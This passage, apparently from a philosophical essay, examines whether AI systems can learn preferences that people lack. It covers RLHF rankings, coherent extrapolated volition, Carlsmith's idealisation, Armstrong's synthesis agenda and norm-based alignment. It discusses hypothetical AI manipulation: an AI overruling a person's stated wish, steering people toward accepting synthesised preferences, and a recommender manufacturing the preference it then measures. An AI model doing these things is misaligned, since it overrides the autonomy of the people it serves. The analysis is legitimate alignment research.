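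The worked example partly supports this defence. The fitted scores put A⁺ above A, which was the only preference the workers showed. If a worker has a gap between A⁺ and B, giving her A⁺ doesn't go against any of her preferences, and the invented ranking settles a choice that had to be made somehow.

It does more harm when the system uses it for other purposes. The fitted gap between A⁺ and B is half as large as the gap between A⁺ and A. A system that trusted the scores would therefore give up something worth almost half as much as the spelling correction to give the frank reply instead of the kind one. None of the workers showed any willingness to make that trade. The chatbot would also give frank replies every time, although a random choice between frank and kind would fit the data just as well. And a robot that treated the ranking as knowledge might overrule a person who asked for kindness.

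Many comparisons have clear answers even when the values behind them conflict. The forum post *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF* gives the example of a user asking how to build a bomb. Helpfulness and harmlessness may have no common scale, but refusing is clearly better for humanity than explaining. The post therefore recommends asking people for one overall comparison instead of scoring the two values separately and adding the scores. This is sensible for choices like the bomb, but it does not help with choosing between a frank reply and a kind one if people have no overall comparison to report.

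### When behaviour cannot reveal a preference

Even when someone has a preference, an observer may be unable to identify it. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how to infer what someone wants from what she does when the observer doesn't know how rational she is. The observer has to split her behaviour into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which represents how she turns her wants into actions. They proved that more than one such split fits her behaviour.

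Ruth always takes X⁺ over X, for example, and at least three explanations fit:

| What Ruth wants | How she chooses | What she takes |
|---|---|---|
| More fruit | She picks the basket she likes best | X⁺ |
| Less fruit | She always picks the basket she likes least | X⁺ |
| Nothing in particular | She picks the fuller basket out of habit | X⁺ |

Watching Ruth in more situations will not help, because each explanation can fit whatever she does. Preferring simple explanations is not enough either. It may count against the second, which seems absurdly complicated, but Mindermann and Armstrong also showed that it does not single out the true explanation, or even exclude others that would lead an AI system to serve her very badly. They conclude that the observer needs "normative" assumptions that observation alone cannot supply, such as that people do not systematically do the opposite of what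 they want.

In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares this with two physical theories that make identical predictions. No data will favour one over the other, but a physicist can use either. With preferences, the choice matters a great deal, because an assistant that accepted the first explanation would bring Ruth more fruit, while one that accepted the second would take her fruit away.

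Armstrong draws a stronger conclusion in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. He argues that "this agent has these preferences" is an interpretation we adopt for some purpose, not a fact about the world. People interpret one another in similar ways because evolution gave them similar capacities for empathy, and this makes the interpretation feel like a fact. He accepts people defining their preferences through empathy and self-reflection, but he thinks an AI system would need the same capacities to reach the same interpretation.

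The commenter Veedrac objected that he really does prefer a happy life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denies this is wrong about the world. He compared preferences to temperature. We can assign numbers to temperatures in many ways, and on some scales hotter things get lower numbers, but some things are still hotter than others. On his view, Mindermann and Armstrong's result shows that the numbers we assign to preferences are arbitrary, not that the preferences are.

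If Veedrac is right, failing to identify a preference is quite different from there being none. Suppose we correctly tell the observer that Ruth picks what she likes best when she has a preference and picks at random when she has none. The observer can now conclude that she prefers X⁺ to X, as she did all along. The same information reveals no preference between X and Y, because Ruth has none, but it explains why her choices between them vary. If Armstrong is right, the contrast is less sharp, because saying that Ruth has a gap is also an interpretation. But it can still be the interpretation that she and the people who know her would give.

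As with language models, a formula that assumes complete preferences can predict Ruth's forced choices even though her preferences have gaps. An observer who relied on the formula would keep asking her questions to find out which basket she really wants, while one who allowed for gaps would bring her either basket.

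## Whether reflection or idealisation can supply missing preferences

Ruth has no rate for trading apples for oranges today, but she might settle on one if she ate little else for a month. So perhaps the observer who brings her either basket has given up too soon. On this proposal, there is a fact about what a person with a gap would prefer if she were better informed and had thought it through, and her gap is just ignorance of that idealised preference. Applied to Ines, the proposal has three premises:

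1. If she reflected for long enough in good conditions, she would come to prefer one flat or to rank them exactly equal.
2. She would reach the same result by any reasonable course of reflection.
3. That result is already her preference, although she doesn't know it yet.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known version of this idea in AI alignment is the goal Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed for a superintelligent AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is for box B, and that someone who knew this and still handed him box A would not be helping him.

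In most cases, supplying one missing fact is not enough. The AI would have to work out what people would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact, Fred hates Steve, but he also hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and without the hatred his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

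He names three ways such a prediction can be unreliable. "Spread" means that several results are likely, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" means that the person's wishes conflict, as when she would not want a banana if she got one but would complain if she didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to her present self.

Yudkowsky allows that the prediction may not always settle. Where the future depends on decisions people have not yet made, he wants the AI to leave their options open and wait. If there is too much spread and muddle, an early version should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. He also sets a higher standard for making something happen than for preventing it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody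 today could understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, applies the same caution to disagreements between people. If almost everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, but people would still differ about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the former and leave the toppings alone. If the method found no agreement about anything, its designers would probably have chosen a silly way to extrapolate. Arbital also considers a person with circular preferences among three toppings. The AI could predict what she would ask for after learning that her preferences were circular. If her answer depended heavily on how this was explained to her, the AI could let her choose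 the topping herself.

So coherent extrapolated volition does not require people to have an undiscovered preference wherever they seem to lack one. If the AI found that Ines might end up preferring either flat, it would have no grounds for telling her which one she preferred, and it would have a good reason to keep both available.

### Whether reflection has an end point

Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. Carlsmith describes this view as roughly his own best guess about the nature of value.

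Carlsmith compares people with a robot whose goal is written in one place in its program. Engineers could make the robot better informed and check that its goal had stayed the same. They would not need to idealise it to learn what it valued, because they could just read the goal. He assumes that people have no such place. Their beliefs, habits and wishes are tangled together, and idealisation is supposed to turn them into a coherent set of values, so there is no earlier set to check the result against.

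The end point could be defined as full information, because Ines would then have nothing left to learn. But anyone who knew everything would be very unlike Ines. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with light bouncing between tiny mirrors. He cannot explain why, but insists that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith sees no obvious way to decide whether this other self has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong.

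Full information might not close Ines's gap, just as it would not close Ruth's. If the facts Ines has now do not determine how much a garden should matter to her compared with a market, it is hard to see why more facts of the same kind would.

Ines could choose her own method of reflection, but she might be as undecided about the method as about the flats. She could use whichever method her idealised self would approve of, but she would already need a method to identify that self. Almost any method would also produce a self who approves of it. If someone brainwashed Ines into caring only about paperclips, she would afterwards approve of the brainwashing because it had made her care about them.

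Idealisation also has no obvious stopping point. Carlsmith considers a rule on which ten copies of a person think for a thousand years while ten more check every step. He asks why not a hundred copies or a billion years, since a longer process might catch mistakes that a shorter one missed. The forum post *coherent extrapolated dreaming* makes a related complaint, that Yudkowsky's proposal depends on a theory of what can become wise but does not provide one.

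Ines might think for an hour, come to prefer the river flat and never change her mind. In this modest sense, Premise 1 is probably true of many ordinary gaps. But a stable preference does not show that her reflection went well, because she could also reach a stable state by ceasing to care where she lived.

### Two orders of reflection

Carlsmith suggests that people who learn the same things in different orders might end up with very different values. The case of Sartre's student, with some invented numbers, can illustrate how this might happen.

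Let w be the weight the student gives to his mother's needs, and 1 − w the weight he gives to the war. If w is above 0.55, he prefers to stay with her. If it is below 0.45, he prefers to leave. In between, he has a gap, and he starts at 0.5. He plans to read two books, one arguing that no cause can have the same claim on him as his mother, and the other that a man who stays at home takes unfair advantage of those who fight.

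While he is undecided, reading either book moves w by 0.3 toward that book's side. Once he has taken a side, reading a book moves w by only 0.1, because he already accepts most of what the book on his own side argues and has a principle to test the other book against.

| | Start | After the first book | After the second book | After rereading both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the book about his mother first | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
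| Reads the book about the war first | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the first case he prefers to stay, and in the second he prefers to leave. In both cases he has read the same books, knows the same facts and has followed the same rule for changing his mind. The rule is reasonable, since people should test new arguments against the conclusions they have already reached. Rereading the books in turn does not make the two versions of him agree, however often he does it.

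A critic could say that the order of reading would not affect an ideal reasoner. Suppose the student reads the books side by side, and each moves him by 0.3. The effects cancel out and he stays at 0.5, as torn as before. Averaging the two final weights, 0.7 and 0.3, also gives 0.5. In this example, removing the effect of the order restores the gap in his preferences. The student could pick an order himself, but if he knew where each one led, he would just be choosing between staying and leaving.

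Carlsmith allows that idealisation may still be useful. Even if his possible idealised selves disagreed about a great deal, he doubts that many of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks. We could treat these selves like Ruth's set of utility functions and count only the rankings they all share as a person's idealised preferences. Both versions of the student would probably prefer a useful posting to a pointless one, but they would disagree about whether to go at all, so his idealised preferences would have a gap too.

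Extrapolating people's preferences further could make them agree less often. *CEV*, a forum discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal, includes the suggestion that an AI should find a coherent version of what humanity wants now before extrapolating it. This might protect what people already agree on, but it would also give more authority to whoever decided how to resolve their present conflicts.

### Whether the result was already a preference

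Even if every reasonable course of reflection would lead Ines to the river flat, Premise 3 could still be false. Fred already preferred having the diamond to not having it, so a fact about the boxes was enough to show which one he should take. But if Ines has no preference between a garden and a market, her reflection has to supply the preference as well.

On Guala's account, for Ines to be disposed to choose the river flat after a month's reflection is different from her being disposed to choose it now. Similarly, ice would flow if someone warmed it, but it is not yet a liquid. Hausman's account also implies that Ines has no preference yet.

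The difference is clearer when the reflection is longer. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist who wonders whether a large random pattern in Conway's Game of Life would eventually die out. After enough schooling, the hunter-gatherer might come to care about this question too, but it would be odd to tell him that he already cares about it.

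People can also reject what they would come to prefer. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an altruist learns that a certain novel would turn him into an egoist, though it contains no falsehoods or obvious errors of logic. He could understand this prediction and reasonably decline to read the book, without refusing to recognise a preference he already has. Carlsmith concludes that people have to create some of their values, and that no hypothetical version of themselves can do it for them unless they choose to defer to it. This is close to Nozick's view that people assign weights to their reasons instead of discovering what those weights are.

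A defender of idealisation could drop premise 3 and offer Ines the prediction as advice, much like a forecast that she would enjoy Vegemite.

### Building a preference from parts

Armstrong accepts that some preferences do not exist until something creates them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a podcast interview, he imagines a country whose elected leader starts to behave like a dictator. Citizens could see this as a tyranny to resist or as an election result to accept. Armstrong says that people who have never considered such a situation have no preference about it. The one they form will depend partly on the order in which they hear about the events.

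Armstrong's research agenda aims to construct a person's utility function from what he calls partial preferences. Someone planning a trip to the cinema might imagine going with a friend and going alone, and judge that going with the friend would be better. Her mental model covers only a tiny part of the world, but her judgement within it is clear. Armstrong looks for preferences in these mental models because he and Mindermann had proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person wants.

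An AI system would collect many such judgements and generalise them, for example by combining the one about the cinema with others about films and friends. It would then put the resulting preferences on a common scale, weight them by how strongly the person feels and combine them. By default, it would add up her preferences about the world, but combine her preferences about what kind of person to be without sacrificing any of them too much. Any strong views she has about how to combine her preferences can override these defaults, but the defaults produce an answer even if she has no such views.

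The choice of scale shows how much can depend on a default. Suppose Ines cares equally about quiet and company, and is considering four places to live:

| | Quiet | Company |
|---|---|---|
| River flat | 10 | 2 |
| Market flat | 0 | 10 |
| Her present flat | 0 | 8 |
| A flat by the motorway | 2 | 0 |

Armstrong's current method gives the best outcome on each measure a score of 1 and the average outcome a score of 0. The averages are 3 for quiet and 5 for company, so the river flat scores (10 − 3)/7 + (2 − 5)/5 = 0.4 and the market flat scores (0 − 3)/7 + (10 − 5)/5 ≈ 0.57. The market flat comes first. Another common method gives the best outcome a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0. The river flat then scores 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 and the market flat 0 + 1 = 1, which puts the river flat first. If Ines has no view about how to compare quiet with company, nothing in her preferences favours either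 method.

Armstrong acknowledges that he has found no intrinsically right way to set the scale, and he aims for an adequate result rather than an ideal one. He thinks that small changes to the method may alter the outcome a great deal but should not make it much worse by the person's present standards, and that if they could lead to disaster, something has gone wrong with the whole approach. This is a good defence when Ines is choosing between two flats she would be happy to live in. It is weaker for Sartre's student, who might see either outcome as a serious betrayal.

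He wants a utility function mainly for stability. He thinks people without one lose value needlessly and that their preferences drift with the order in which they meet their options. Petersen's results weaken the first point, because an agent can have gaps in its preferences and still avoid a sure loss. The second point fits the student, whose final preference depended on which book he read first. A utility function would prevent this, but the designers' defaults might determine his preference instead.

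Armstrong does not want to solve the problem by repeated idealisation. He imagines a version of himself who keeps wanting to be more compassionate. This self comes to value insects as much as people, then rocks as much as people, and finally removes humanity to protect the mountains. Each version of him approves of the next. Armstrong therefore wants the result to stay close to the person's actual preferences, however untidy they are.

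### How much to design by hand

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* objects that the agenda relies on too many hand-designed parts. Researchers in image recognition spent years designing features by hand, then got better results from larger models with more computing power and almost no hand-designed features. The critic suspects the same will happen with learning human values. The post also objects that people reason unreliably about how to combine their own preferences, so an AI that follows their views on this could do worse with each further step.

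In the podcast, Armstrong replies to the comparison with image recognition that researchers in that field can check whether a program has labelled a picture correctly, so they can discover which designs work. He has no correct utility function to check his results against. More data about people would be consistent with many different utility functions, and he uses hand-made rules to exclude those that would be disastrous, such as ones that are far too simple.

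This is a good reply where preferences are missing. If Ines has no preference that depends on the choice of scale, no amount of data about her will show that one scale is correct. But he could use large models to find out which preferences she does have, and apply his rules only where she has none. His reply also doesn't answer the second objection. If people reason badly about how to combine their preferences, giving their views priority over the defaults could make the result worse.

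### When an assistant creates the preference it learns

Armstrong expects people to reject almost any set of preferences that a machine presents as theirs, simply because a machine produced it. In his agenda, he raises the possibility that people might want the AI to steer them subtly towards accepting the result if it were safe enough.

The philosopher Sarah Raskoff gives a reason to worry about such steering in her work on nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents options that predictably affect what people choose. A cafeteria can get people to eat more healthily by putting healthy food where they will notice it. Defenders of nudges say that people remain free to choose. Raskoff objects that this overlooks people with gaps in their preferences, including patients choosing between further chemotherapy that is unlikely to work and a comfortable death in a hospice. When people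 settle such a gap by deciding what matters to them or what kind of person to be, they exercise what she calls formative autonomy.

Raskoff describes two ways a nudge can interfere with this. Suppose someone has no preference between law and another career, and a nudge leads her into law. She may "drift", never deciding whether she would rather have done something else. Or she may "adapt", coming to prefer law only because she is now a lawyer. Raskoff thinks adapting is arguably worse, because whoever nudged her has in effect given her a preference. Raskoff does not claim that every such nudge is wrong overall, and admits it is puzzling how anyone could settle a gap rationally.

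An assistant that learns from the person it influences could mistake its own effect for her preference. Suppose Ines has no preference between river flats and market flats, but 80% of the time chooses whichever is listed first. If her assistant always lists a river flat first, she will choose it 80% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula will then score river flats about 1.4 higher than market flats, just as it would if she really liked them that much more. The assistant will have a reason to keep listing them first, and nothing in her choices will correct the mistake.

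The assistant could detect this by putting the flats in random order. If Ines has only drifted, she would then choose each kind about half the time, and the apparent preference would disappear. But if she has lived by the river for a year and come to love it, she will choose river flats in any order. The assistant will be right that she prefers them now, although it helped to create the preference.

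Designers could also make sure that the assistant gains nothing by influencing what it learns, and Armstrong has worked on ways to do this. But an assistant with no incentive to influence Ines can still influence her by accident, because every list has some order. Armstrong acknowledges in his agenda that even asking her which flat she prefers may prompt her to form a preference. He therefore favours short hypothetical questions that disturb the person as little as possible. An assistant could also tell Ines that her choices seem to depend on the order of the list, and let her decide whether to think further.

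### Norms for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should stop treating preferences as the basic target. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach, which models people as approximately maximising a utility function and aims to make AI systems satisfy the preferences it represents. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, that some of these values may be incommensurable, and that preferences vary with time and context. They think learning a single score may work for a narrow task in which people are willing to trade their values against each other, but is unsuitable for a general assistant.

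Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow norms that suit its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on these norms. An assistant that helps people find flats might have to disclose flood risk, ignore commissions from landlords and vary the order of its lists. It could do this for Ines without knowing which flat she preferred, or whether she preferred either.

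Kangyu Wang objects that such norms have gaps too. People can agree that the chatbot that had to comment on a woman's short story should be honest and kind, without agreeing on how much extra kindness would justify being a little less frank. If the norms permit either reply, a developer who needs a single score for each reply will have to invent a ranking again.

Gaps in norms, however, are easier to close openly. The people who negotiate the norms can agree that the chatbot will be frank about short stories, much as a country decides which side of the road to drive on. They don't have to claim that the woman wanted this. Others could know the rule in advance and argue for a different one.

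That would be a poor way to settle whether the student should stay with his mother or leave for the war, because he would still have to decide which mattered more to him. In such cases, the norm could require the assistant to describe both options fairly, without ranking them, and leave the decision to him. The assistant would still have to decide which option to describe first.
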